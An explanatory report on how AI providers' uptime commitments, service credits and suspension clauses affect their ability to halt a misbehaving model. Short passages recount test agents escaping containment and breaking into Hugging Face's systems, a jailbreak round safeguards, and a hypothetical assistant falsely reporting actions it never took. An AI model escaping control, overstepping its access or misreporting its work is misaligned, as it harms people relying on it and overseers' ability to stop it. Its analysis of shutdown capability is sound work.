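# Uptime commitments and the ability to halt a misbehaving AI model

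## Deployed models, uptime and what it means to halt one

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to AI models over the internet, and banks, hospitals, software firms and government offices build services on them. These customers need the models to be available, so sellers commonly promise a level of uptime in their contracts. If a seller discovers that a deployed model behaves in ways nobody intended, it may have to restrict the model, withdraw it or return to an earlier version, and any of these steps can interrupt customers' services.

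The provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it. Often it also developed the model. A customer is a business or public body that buys access and builds on it, and end users are the people the customer serves. Uptime is the share of a period in which the service answers requests, as the contract defines it.

### How a model reaches its users

A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to compute answers. To run the model, someone has to load the weights into the memory of specialised processors, and a large model does not fit on one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) reports that the company splits its models across tens of chips or more. The company serves them on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality of answer from each.

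*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, by the Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), describes how a request moves through such a system. The request arrives at a gateway, and a load balancer passes it to a healthy server with spare capacity. On that server, an inference engine, the program that has loaded the model's weights, computes the answer and sends it back. A separate control layer holds each model's settings and the rules for routing traffic. With this design, a provider can replace one version of a model with another by rerouting requests, and can leave the old weights in place.

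Individuals mostly reach the model through an app. A customer's software can send requests to it through the provider's application programming interface (API). Customers can also buy the model from a cloud company that resells it, which makes it less obvious who could turn it off.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells models from many developers through its Bedrock service. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock manual, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that Amazon owns and operates and the developer cannot access. On Bedrock, Amazon is therefore the provider in the sense given above and Anthropic is only the developer, although the manual calls the developer the "model provider". AWS also sells Claude through a second product, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. A bank that buys Claude through AWS may need either Amazon's or Anthropic's engineers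 to stop the model, depending on which product it bought. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options, one on Microsoft's machines and one on Anthropic's. Anthropic operates the service in both, and Microsoft's marketplace handles billing.

### Server failure, misuse and misbehaviour

Uptime figures are designed to detect server failures. Ranganathan and colleagues measure availability as successful requests divided by valid ones, excluding client-side faults. They sorted 156 serious incidents on their platform between April and June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, mostly as timeouts or exhausted resources. Another 20% came from infrastructure, such as faulty machines, 16% from configuration mistakes and 4% from operations, such as badly handled rollouts. Roughly three quarters of the incidents showed up as a generic server error code. The classification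 has no category for a model that runs without faults but behaves badly. The closest match is a handful of invalid outputs, which the engineers attributed to misconfiguration.

Misuse is different because the model works but a person uses it to do harm. Cloud companies look for this, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for activity that breaks Amazon's terms or the developer's. Fear of misuse also prompted the best-known halt so far, in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with tasks such as cyberattacks.

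Misbehaviour means conduct by the model that its developer did not intend and would not accept. It may result from training, from the provider's standing instructions to the model, or from a cause nobody has yet found. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts two cases that differ greatly in seriousness. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting material about South Africa and "white genocide" into answers on unrelated subjects, and continued despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing some 1,200 agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate and got out to the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face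 managed to end the attack but could not tell who was behind it. Four days passed before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

Most misbehaviour in a commercial service would be less dramatic than that and easy to miss. In an invented example, a bank runs a support assistant on a rented model, and the provider updates the model. After the update, when customers report a card payment they don't recognise, the assistant tells them that the bank has blocked the card and will refund the money. The bank has done neither. Each answer arrives within two seconds, in the right format and with a success code, and the health checks pass. The servers answer all 50,000 requests they receive that day, so uptime is 100%, even though some customers' stolen cards still work.

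In *The AI Resilience Gap*, the Oxford computer scientist Shelby (2026) uses the term silent degradation for a model that keeps running while its decisions get worse. Shelby's example is a credit-scoring model at a firm that starts to serve a new kind of applicant. The model scores every application on time, but its decisions get steadily worse, so the service is "continuously available and continuously wrong". To notice, the firm would have to check the answers themselves and decide beforehand how much error counts as failure. A firm can do that fairly easily with a model it hosts. Shelby concedes that it is considerably harder with a model behind someone else's interface, where the version may change without notice.

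From outside, a server fault can look like a misbehaving model. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs, all in Anthropic's serving system, made Claude's answers worse intermittently for weeks. One bug sent ordinary requests to servers configured for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but after a routine change to the load balancing it affected 16% in the worst hour. Because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Claude kept answering, and Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because the model recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company eventually posted an incident on its public status page under the heading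 *Model output quality* (2025). A provider that receives complaints about bad answers may not know for some time whether to repair a server, ban a user or withdraw a model.

### What counts as a halt, and who can order one

A halt is any step that wholly or partly stops a deployed model. The mildest form is a restriction, in which the model keeps running but loses some users, uses, tools or abilities. A rollback replaces the current model, or its instructions, with an earlier version. A suspension ends access with the intention of restoring it later. A withdrawal removes the model from all its users.

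The idea of graded responses dates back to at least 2023, when O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out a range of them in *Deployment corrections*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The range ran from blocking particular users to removing a model from the market, and they expected developers to combine the steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) has a similar ladder for whole platforms, which starts with slowing down access and suspending a single customer, goes on to retiring one version with notice, and ends with closing the platform in a catastrophe. Some responses are very mild. After criticism of how ChatGPT handled users in distress, OpenAI changed how it answers personal questions and added reminders to take a break. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to real incidents, lists this change under restrictions on systems and features.

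For the bank's assistant the options would look roughly like this.

| Form of halt | What happens to the assistant | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | It stops handling card disputes, or loses a tool | The bank; the provider |
| Rollback | It runs on the version from before Tuesday | The provider; the bank, if the old version is still on sale |
| Suspension | It goes offline until someone has fixed the fault | The bank, for its own assistant; the provider, for one customer or all |
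| Withdrawal | The model disappears for every customer | The provider; a cloud host, for the copies it runs |

The bank can act fastest because it needs nobody's permission to switch off its own assistant, but it cannot repair the model or protect the customers of other banks that use it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly has organisations that use a model disable the affected application and contain whatever they have connected to it, while providers revoke access, roll back to a known safe version or limit what an agent can do.

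Governments are missing from the table because they can order a halt but must rely on someone else to carry it out. In the June 2026 case, the Commerce Department issued the order, as a US official confirmed to reporters for Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, as Perez recounts, so it disabled both models for everyone.

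A provider that halts its model may not fully stop an agent that uses it. When a model "sends a payment", it only outputs a request, which a separate program, usually under the customer's control, carries out. Perez therefore counts six places where someone could intervene: the model's output, the program's connections to other services, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. Different firms control them, and stopping one leaves the others running. The program may still execute instructions it received before the provider stopped the model, and if the bank cuts off one tool, the program may try another. None of these interventions recalls a payment that has already gone through.

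Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents from a public database that goes back to 2003 and found that only 241 involved a stop of any kind. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76 of these stops, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, platforms or cloud hosts for 34, and automatic cut-offs inside the system for 32. These counts are only a rough guide to who stops harmful AI, because the database includes cars and robots as well as chatbots, two language models did the first round of classification, and a company that quietly stops a problem before anyone is hurt will seldom appear in it. Still, agencies and courts together ordered more stops than companies chose to make, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the developer is the one who halts a harmful system.

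All of this assumes that someone still controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues' scheme excludes models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer has no practical way to restrict a copy that someone else holds.

### Why continuity and halting pull apart

If uptime is measured as the share of requests answered, the bank's assistant has 100% uptime while it misleads people and 0% once the provider suspends it. Whether the provider then owes the bank anything depends on the contract. Rolling back to an earlier version might cause a few minutes of downtime, or none, so the uptime commitment conflicts most with halting the model when no good earlier version exists or nobody yet knows what is wrong.

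There are reasons beyond contracts to keep a model running. A shutdown can break the applications that customers have built, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that in some industries this could cause serious economic harm or loss of life. In one of their scenarios, the developer limits use of a model for everyone except customers it has listed in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. Shelby similarly argues that a regulated firm can be in serious difficulty if it has no way to carry on without a model, even one that is accurate, fair and well documented.

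However, a fault in a model repeats itself. A human clerk who misunderstands the refund policy misleads only the customers that clerk serves, while a model with the same misunderstanding can mislead customers whenever refunds come up, at every bank that uses it, for as long as it runs. The people a suspension would cut off are easy to count, but the evidence of harm from carrying on may be only a few complaints and a suspicion, so providers may tend to wait too long. They could also stop a model too readily, and Perez wants the law to weigh both risks together.

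Halting a misbehaving assistant can harm the same people as leaving it running. Suppose a customer of the hypothetical bank sees a strange payment at eleven on a Saturday night. If the assistant is running, it falsely tells her that the bank has blocked her card, so she stops worrying even though the card still works. If the bank has switched the assistant off and its phone line closed at six, she can't reach anyone, and the card still works. She is better off only if the bank has switched the assistant off and offers another way to block the card, such as a night desk or a button in the app.

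## What an uptime commitment promises and what a breach costs

If the bank's provider suspends the assistant's model for a day, the bank may get some of its money back. The amount depends on the service-level agreement (SLA), the contract terms that promise a level of uptime and state what the provider owes for missing it. The provider usually owes only a service credit, a discount on the bill. In OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), the phrase instead means a balance that a customer buys in advance or receives in a promotion.

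Contracts usually measure uptime by the month. In its simplest form the calculation is:

uptime = (total minutes − downtime minutes) / total minutes

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, and a promise of 99.5% allows 216 minutes, or 3.6 hours. A model that is down for 24 hours has an uptime of 96.7% for the month. One that went offline on the evening of 12 June and stayed offline until the end of the month, as two Claude models did in 2026, would have an uptime of about 39%.

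### What the cloud companies promise

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all publish SLAs for models they host. Microsoft's terms of December 2025 cover Azure AI Foundry Models, the successor to its Azure OpenAI service, but only the standard tier and the models Microsoft sells directly. Amazon's terms are in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023). Google's are in Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, revised on 30 June 2026. All three rely on the code a server returns with each response. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s mean the server failed.

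| | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised uptime | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5%, or 95% for models "designated for shorter availability" |
| What counts as downtime | The share of requests that return an error code, averaged over every minute | The share of requests that return code 500, averaged over five-minute intervals | Any stretch of five minutes or more in which over 5% of valid requests return a code in the 500s |
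| Main exclusions | Government action and other outside causes; previews; planned maintenance; slow answers | Outside causes; the customer's own errors; suspension of the customer's access; "an inoperable model" | Outside causes; previews; usage quotas; abuse; requests that draw on Google Search |
| Credit steps | 10% below 99.9%; 25% below 99% | 10% below 99.9%; 25% below 99%; 100% below 95% | 10% below 99.5%; 25% below 99%; 50% below 95% |
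| Largest credit | 25% of the fees | 100% of the month's charges in that region | 50% of the month's bill |
| Are credits the sole remedy? | Yes | Yes, unless the main contract provides otherwise | Yes |

How a provider defines downtime matters as much as the percentage it promises. If 4% of a customer's requests fail, spread evenly over the month, Microsoft and AWS would put uptime at 96% and owe a 25% credit. Google would record no downtime, because the error rate never passes 5%. Google's rule is more generous to the customer in a short, severe failure. If half of all requests fail for an hour, Google counts the whole hour, while the other two count the equivalent of 30 minutes.

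AWS counts only error code 500, which, read literally, leaves out 503, the standard code for a service that is temporarily unavailable. OVHcloud's *AI Service Level Agreement* (2025), from a smaller cloud company, covers both codes but is less generous in other ways. Downtime counts only from when the customer opens a support ticket, and credits are capped at 30% of the monthly invoice. The agreement also excludes bugs that have no known commercially reasonable solution, and a provider could try to apply that description to much model misbehaviour.

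Google's 95% category is new and does not appear in the May 2026 version, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*. A 95% commitment allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, so Google could take one of these models offline for a full day without breaching it.

Customers must claim credits themselves. Google Cloud gives them 30 days and requires log files, while Microsoft gives them 60 days. AWS requires them to list every five-minute interval in which availability fell short, which could mean 288 entries after a day-long outage.

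### Plans without an SLA

The companies that develop the models promise less when they sell directly. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the standard tier of its API as having "best-effort availability" and gives no figure. Anthropic's Priority Tier, for customers who committed to a certain capacity, had an uptime target of 99.9% in August 2025, but the target is now 99.5%. Anthropic no longer sells this tier, and existing customers cannot use it for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5.

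A target is also weaker than a commitment, since a company can miss it without owing anything. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) announced a target of 99.5% uptime for customers who reserve capacity on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Oddly, that is lower than the 99.9% in the general Bedrock agreement.

OpenAI offers SLAs on some plans. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime for every model on this more expensive service, up to GPT-6.2 Astra. *Scale Tier for API Customers* lists the same figure for enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance. Its chart also shows 99.5% for ordinary pay-as-you-go use, but not as a commitment. An older copy of the Fast mode page, from when OpenAI called the service Priority processing, has a footnote limiting the SLA to enterprise customers. None of these pages lists credit tiers for missed uptime. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* mentions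 credits only for missed speed targets, and only under "eligible Enterprise agreements".

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard business terms contain a published uptime SLA, according to Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*, though Redress is a consultancy with a commercial interest in pointing out such gaps. Large customers may well have privately negotiated better terms. A provider that halts a model it sells directly probably owes its other customers no uptime credit, whatever the reason.

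### Wrong, harmful and refused answers

Under all three cloud companies' definitions, the service counts as available when the assistant gives false assurances about stolen cards, helps someone commit a crime, or refuses a request. Refusals count because "I can't help with that" normally reaches the customer's software as an ordinary response.

This gives the provider a reason to prefer some forms of halt to others. Measured uptime stays at 100% if the provider makes the assistant refuse all questions about card disputes, but falls if the provider takes the model offline for the same reason, even though a customer with a stolen card gets no help from the assistant in either case.

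Some contracts also promise speed. For customers with reserved capacity, Google Cloud sets a target of 60 tokens (fragments of words) per second for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counts only successful responses longer than 75 tokens. A false answer of 80 tokens meets the target if the model generates it quickly enough. OpenAI has similar targets for GPT-5.6 and most earlier models but none for the GPT-6 family.

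Companies mostly disclaim responsibility for the content of answers. Anthropic has consumers acknowledge that outputs may contain material inaccuracies even when their detail makes them look accurate, and that actions "may not be error free". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) rules out any warranty that test versions of its services will run without interruption or error. Their caution is reasonable because they cannot know what the right answer would be for each customer.

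For a narrow task, though, a customer and a provider could agree on a test. The bank might send the assistant 200 questions with known answers every hour, and the contract might treat the hour as downtime if more than ten answers were wrong. The test would cover only the bank's own use, and someone would have to keep the questions up to date. But false reassurances about cards would then count toward downtime, which they don't under today's definitions.

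### Measured uptime

The Claude API has often fallen short of the usual targets. Anthropic reported availability of around 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, according to the Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). The institute, which studies data centres, calls this substandard for business software. A month at that level would earn customers a 10% credit on any of the three cloud companies' scales.

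The figures have improved since. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's status page (2026) showed uptime over the previous 90 days of 99.17% for the API and 98.82% for the claude.ai website. On 26 August the figures were 99.46% and 99.36%. The API still had nearly 12 hours of downtime in 90 days.

The August figure also shows how little a status page may reveal about a halt. It covers 90 days, including all of the roughly 18 days in June when two Claude models were unavailable. If Anthropic had counted those days as downtime for the API, the figure would have been at most about 80%. Anthropic's *Claude Status* (2026) reports on products, such as the API or the website, and not on individual models. Losing two models therefore barely affects the API's figure as long as the API answers requests for others.

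OpenAI's numbers look much better. In late November 2026 it reported 99.97% uptime for its APIs, but 99.26% for ChatGPT. These figures are averages over all tiers, models and types of error, and OpenAI warns that individual customers' uptime may differ. The two companies may also measure uptime differently, so the gap between them could be smaller or larger than it looks.

Averages also don't show how quickly one incident can use up a month's allowance. On 16 November 2026, a fault affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 and other models for 73 minutes. A customer whose requests all failed during that time had more downtime than the 43.2 minutes a month that a 99.9% promise allows.

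Outside trackers can make outages look far worse than they are. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's status page, shows an open incident for 371 of the 720 hours in June. This does not mean Claude was down for half the month, because an incident can stay open while it affects only one feature or a few users.

### What a halt would cost in credits

Suppose the bank spends $1,000 a day on one model, or $30,000 in a 30-day month. The provider halts the model, the bank's software keeps sending requests throughout the halt, and every request returns code 500. If the halt counts as downtime, the bank would receive the following credits under the AWS and Google credit tiers.

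| | 24-hour halt (96.7%) | Halt from 12 June to the end of the month (about 39%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's bill for the month | $29,000 | $11,700 |
| Credit from AWS | $7,250 | $11,700 |
| Credit from Google Cloud | $7,250, or nothing for a model with a 95% promise | $5,850 |
| Credit if the contract excludes the halt | $0 | $0 |
| Sales the provider loses | $1,000 | $18,300 |

Microsoft's steps would also give 25% for a halt that fills exactly one day, but a longer halt could earn a smaller credit. For pay-as-you-go services, Microsoft measures uptime over the 30 days ending on the first day of an incident. Read literally, this rule would count only the first evening of the June halt, and the credit would be 10%, or about $3,000. Pingoru's *Microsoft Foundry (Azure AI) Outage History* reproduces an alert about reduced availability of the model GPT-5.2 in seven regions, which lasted about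 20 hours from 23:20 on 9 March 2026. Only 40 minutes fell on the first day, so even if every request had failed in those minutes, the measured uptime would have been just above 99.9%. Microsoft may apply the rule more generously in practice.

It is unclear whether a safety halt counts as downtime. None of the three agreements has an exclusion written for a provider that chooses to stop a model because of how it behaves. Microsoft explicitly excludes government action, which would cover an order like the one in June, and all three exclude causes outside the company's control. AWS's exclusion for "an inoperable model" seems to be about software that crashes, whereas a misbehaving model may run normally. AWS also excludes suspensions that the main contract permits, and the next section covers how far those rights extend.

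The bank could lose its service credit even without an exclusion. After a withdrawal, the servers might return a 404, the usual code for a model that does not exist, and neither AWS nor Google counts codes in the 400s against uptime. AWS also measures only requests for models that "are available on Amazon Bedrock", and a withdrawn model arguably isn't.

A customer with a good fallback may receive the smallest credit. AWS and Microsoft both treat any interval in which the customer sends no requests as 100% available. If the bank moves its traffic from the halted model to another company's model after an hour, its measured uptime for the month is 99.86%, even though the halt lasted all day. Its credit drops from $7,250 to $2,900.

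### Credits against lost sales

Service credits can be large enough to influence a provider, because in a short halt they can cost more than the lost sales. A one-day halt loses the provider a thirtieth of a month's sales, or about 3%, while the credit is 25% of the remaining bill. If the halt counts as downtime and every customer claims, credits exceed lost sales for halts of between 43 minutes and 15 days at AWS's rates, and between 3.6 hours and ten days at Google's standard rates.

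Fortune reported in November 2026, from a securities filing, that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which works out to about $185 million a day. If Anthropic shut down everything for a day and owed every customer a 25% credit, the credits would total about $1.3 billion, seven times the lost day's revenue.

But Anthropic has published no such commitment, and on its standard API tier it appears to owe nothing for downtime. Its cost is the lost sales, which are at most $185 million a day. That figure covers the whole company, and subscribers who have already paid for the month will not stop paying because of a one-day halt. If only one model is halted, many customers will use another Claude model, and some will run their jobs the next day.

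Even for the cloud companies, credits probably deter halting less than one would expect from the arithmetic. Customers have to claim them, the halt may not qualify, and a credit for future use costs the provider only what it takes to run the extra requests, which is less than the credit's face value. On the published terms, lost revenue is the more dependable deterrent, because the provider loses it whether or not customers file claims. Credits matter mainly where a large customer has negotiated an SLA without the usual exclusions.

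Customers cannot recover the cost of a halt through credits. If the bank has to bring in 40 extra staff to answer phones, its credit is still a fraction of its model bill. Microsoft explicitly rules out credits for lost revenue or operating costs.

Damage to reputation is harder to estimate. The Uptime Institute expects that poor reliability may slow the adoption of AI in critical business systems. Yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year when its API's availability sometimes fell to about 99%. Revenue might have grown faster with better uptime, but customers evidently tolerated a lot of outages. They may tolerate a deliberate halt less, particularly if nobody can tell them when the model will return.

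### Error budgets

The uptime target can also influence a company's own decision to halt a model, even when no customer is making a claim. Engineers who run large online services treat the downtime a target allows as an error budget. At 99.9%, the budget is 43.2 minutes a month, which covers failures from both broken machines and bad updates. While some budget remains, the team can release new versions freely. Once it runs out, a common rule is to stop releasing and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. This gives people who want new features and people who want stability a way to settle their disagreements.

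If a safety halt draws on the same budget, a single 24-hour suspension uses up 33 months' allowance at 99.9%, or nearly seven months' at 99.5%. The team would then have to freeze its releases, possibly including the one that repairs the model, unless the rule exempts urgent fixes. An engineer who suspects that the assistant is misleading people about their cards would know that stopping it will delay colleagues' work, while letting it run uses none of the budget. Unrelated faults would also affect the decision, because at 99.9% a team that lost 40 minutes to a faulty router on the 3rd would have almost nothing left for a precautionary halt on the 20th.

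Fully exempting safety halts from the uptime commitment creates other problems. A manager could relabel an embarrassing outage as a safety halt. The people who release models would also have less reason to test them thoroughly. And a model that its provider has to stop every month is unreliable for customers, whatever the cause.

It would probably be better for the provider to report all unavailability to customers but count safety halts against a separate downtime budget that never triggers a freeze on releases. After each halt, the provider would ask whether better testing could have prevented the halt. Quick rollbacks don't need a separate budget. If switching to an earlier version interrupts service for four minutes, a team with a 99.9% target can do it ten times a month and stay within its ordinary budget.

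## When the contract lets a provider suspend a model

AWS owes no credit for a suspension that its main contract permits, and other providers can also rely on their general terms when they cut off a customer. Most of these terms seem aimed at misbehaving customers, so it is often unclear whether they cover a misbehaving model.

Suppose engineers at the provider of the bank's assistant confirm that the model regularly gives people false reports of having done things, both at the bank and at many other customers. The provider wants to take the model offline tonight. Nobody has attacked the service, the customers have kept to their contracts, and no government has ordered a suspension.

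### Anthropic's and OpenAI's suspension clauses

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for businesses, the company may suspend a customer's access to all or part of its services if:

- there is a risk to the services or an attack on them;
- the customer or its users break the law, Anthropic's policies or its restrictions on use;
- the law prohibits Anthropic from serving the customer, or doing so would materially raise its costs;
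- a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide access.

A reasonable belief is enough for every ground except the last. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but it doesn't promise advance warning. It accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 lets OpenAI limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if this is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer first, unless it is reasonably necessary to act without notice. In an emergency, it must also try to tailor the measure narrowly to the emergency. If the assistant misled people only about card disputes, OpenAI would have to consider blocking that subject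 before taking the whole model offline.

The agreement defines a Security Emergency by how people use the model. The term covers use of the services, by the customer or its end users, that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of other people's rights, or liability.

OpenAI has since updated the agreement, effective 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms. The machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives the third ground as "necessity to prevent harm". This wording is looser than the 2025 text, so a customer with a newer contract should check how it defines a Security Emergency.

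### Do they cover a model that deceives people?

Anthropic's best argument would be that the deceptive model is a risk to its services. In ordinary English, a risk to a service is something that might damage it, such as an attack or an overload, but this model endangers people with stolen cards. Anthropic could reply that a service is already damaged if nobody can trust its answers. An arbitrator might accept that, since Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief. But Anthropic disclaims the accuracy of answers in its terms for both businesses and consumers, and false answers are harder to call a risk to the service if they are part of the service as sold.

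The other grounds fit worse. Anthropic could suspend the model without waiting for an order if it reasonably believed the law prohibited it from providing the service. Deceiving consumers may be illegal, but a rule that stops the bank from misleading its own customers might not prohibit Anthropic from providing the service. The cost ground could apply if Anthropic had to pay people to check every answer, though it would be an odd reason to give for a safety halt.

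Anthropic may not need the suspension clause. Its standard terms offer the services "as available", with no promise that use will be uninterrupted or that a particular model will remain available. If it withdraws one model while the API still answers requests for others, it has arguably broken no promise. In that case, the clause is useful mainly because it rules out liability.

OpenAI has promised more, committing that it "will deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term". ConductAtlas still found that wording in the agreement in July 2026. OpenAI therefore has a greater need for a contractual right to stop providing the services.

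OpenAI's definition of a Security Emergency doesn't require anyone to be at fault, so it could apply even though the bank has not misused anything. A woman who asks the bank's assistant about a strange payment is using the services, and that use could reasonably result in harm to her. Read literally, the definition covers every such conversation. But OpenAI also undertakes to restore access once it verifies that the customer has resolved the problem. That suggests a narrower meaning, because the customer here is the bank, which can't repair OpenAI's model. OpenAI could defend the literal reading, but it would be relying on words that its lawyers probably chose with misuse in mind.

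OpenAI's earlier *Business terms* (2023) allowed suspension to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability" to the company, its services or any third party, regardless of who or what caused it, which easily covered a misbehaving model. The later, narrower wording better protects customers against arbitrary suspension, but it also makes OpenAI's right to stop its own model less clear, perhaps unintentionally.

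OpenAI may also be able to rely on its *Usage Policies*, which reserve the right to withhold access where the company reasonably believes this necessary to protect "our service or users or anyone else". The Services Agreement incorporates the policies but ranks them last if documents conflict. If the agreement's three grounds for suspension are a complete list, they override the policies; otherwise, the policies add a fourth. OpenAI could argue that the list is incomplete because the agreement does not say it may suspend "only" on those grounds. The customer could respond that the policies' sentence on withholding access comes from a passage about enforcing rules against users.

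Both companies' contracts also excuse failures caused by circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control. That would be a weak defence for suspending a misbehaving model, because the company trained the model, and it would be awkward to offer in public.

### One customer or all of them

Suspension clauses concern "Customer's access". They fit a case where a bank's users are running a scam and the provider cuts off the bank. When a provider withdraws a model from everyone, it cuts off thousands of customers who have done nothing wrong, and if it relies on its right to suspend, it needs a valid ground under every contract.

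In the case of the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the legal ground for suspension clearly covered foreign nationals. For a customer with only American users, Anthropic would also have had to argue that it reasonably believed it couldn't lawfully serve anyone whose nationality it couldn't check. That argument seems fair.

AWS's general customer agreement, as of 2025, also focused on the customer's conduct. Amazon could suspend a customer who broke the agreement, didn't pay, or used its services in a way that posed a security risk, might harm other customers' systems or might create liability. The exclusion in Amazon's SLA therefore fits the suspension of a bank much better than the removal of a Claude model from Bedrock for everyone, because after a removal the bank itself isn't suspended and can still use every other model on the service.

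When a developer sells through a reseller, the developer's terms don't govern the reseller's customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require any partner holding a model's weights to carry out the developer's decisions to restrict or withdraw it. A reseller under that requirement would want matching rights in its contracts with customers. Otherwise, one contract could require it to stop supplying the model while another required it to continue.

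### Updates, retirement and termination

A provider can also change the product instead of suspending the customer. OpenAI may update its services, but it must notify the customer if an update materially reduces what they can do. The customer then has five business days to give 30 days' written notice that it is leaving. The clause does not require OpenAI to send its notice before the update, so OpenAI could immediately remove the deceptive model, switch the bank to another one and then send an email. This is probably OpenAI's best option where a substitute exists, and it would also cover a rollback. The argument would be weaker if OpenAI took its whole API offline, because that is hard to describe as an update.

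The bank's right to leave may be expensive to use. If a contract ends early, the customer must immediately pay whatever remains of its minimum spending commitment, unless it terminated "for cause". It is unclear whether leaving because of an update qualifies. Suppose the bank has committed to spend $365,000 over a year and has paid $120,000. If it leaves, it might immediately owe the remaining $245,000.

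Customers have much weaker protection when they use test versions. OpenAI can change a beta service at any time without notice, accepts no liability for it, and gives customers no right to leave if an update reduces the service. A provider could keep its freedom to halt a model by labelling it a preview for longer, but cautious customers might then refuse to build on it.

Providers also retire old models routinely. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Waiting 60 days is too slow in an emergency, but a published retirement date may lead customers to expect the model to last until then. Whether they could enforce the date depends on the contract. Anthropic's agreement consists only of its terms and the documents they incorporate, which probably don't include a schedule on a help page. OpenAI warrants that its services will materially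 conform to its documentation, including what it publishes, so its customers might have a better claim.

Anthropic can also end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement includes no right to terminate without cause. Thirty days is too long to leave the deceptive assistant running, and ending the contract would cut the bank off from every Claude model. But Anthropic's 30-day right could limit a claim for wrongful suspension, since Anthropic could argue that it was never bound to supply the bank for more than another month.

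### What the bank could recover

If an arbitrator decided that the provider had no right to halt the model, Anthropic's exclusion of liability for suspensions would probably not apply, but its general limits on liability would. Both companies cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. For a bank that spends $1,000 a day, the cap is at most $365,000, and much less if the bank became a customer recently.

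Neither company pays for lost profits. Anthropic also excludes the cost of substitute services, which would probably rule out a claim for a replacement model and perhaps for the extra staff who answered the phones. OpenAI doesn't list substitutes among its exclusions, so the bank might recover some of that cost, up to the cap.

OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Because a halt is always deliberate, a customer might call it wilful misconduct, but stopping a model to protect people hardly fits that description. A provider that invented a safety reason to free its chips for a bigger customer would be at greater risk of losing the cap's protection.

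The bank is unlikely to get a ruling while the halt lasts. Before starting arbitration, either side must try to settle the dispute informally, for 45 days under Anthropic's terms and 60 under OpenAI's. Anthropic's terms let a customer ask a court for an order in the meantime. OpenAI's exception for court orders covers only abuse of its services and infringement of intellectual property, so it wouldn't help a bank that wanted its access to the model restored.

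Leaving the deceptive model running may cost the provider even less. Under OpenAI's agreement, the bank is solely responsible for judging whether answers are accurate. If someone sues OpenAI over the bank's application or the model's output, such as a cardholder who lost money because of the assistant, the bank must cover OpenAI's costs, and the cap doesn't limit this obligation. Anthropic's customers cover only claims about their own inputs and data, or about prohibited uses. Courts may not enforce every part of such terms, but the terms give providers little financial reason to stop a harmful model quickly.

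### An explicit right to halt

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues proposed that contracts explicitly allow a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. They warned that a developer without such terms could face legal risks. They also wanted uptime commitments to include exceptions for extraordinary cases, so that a developer would not feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back.

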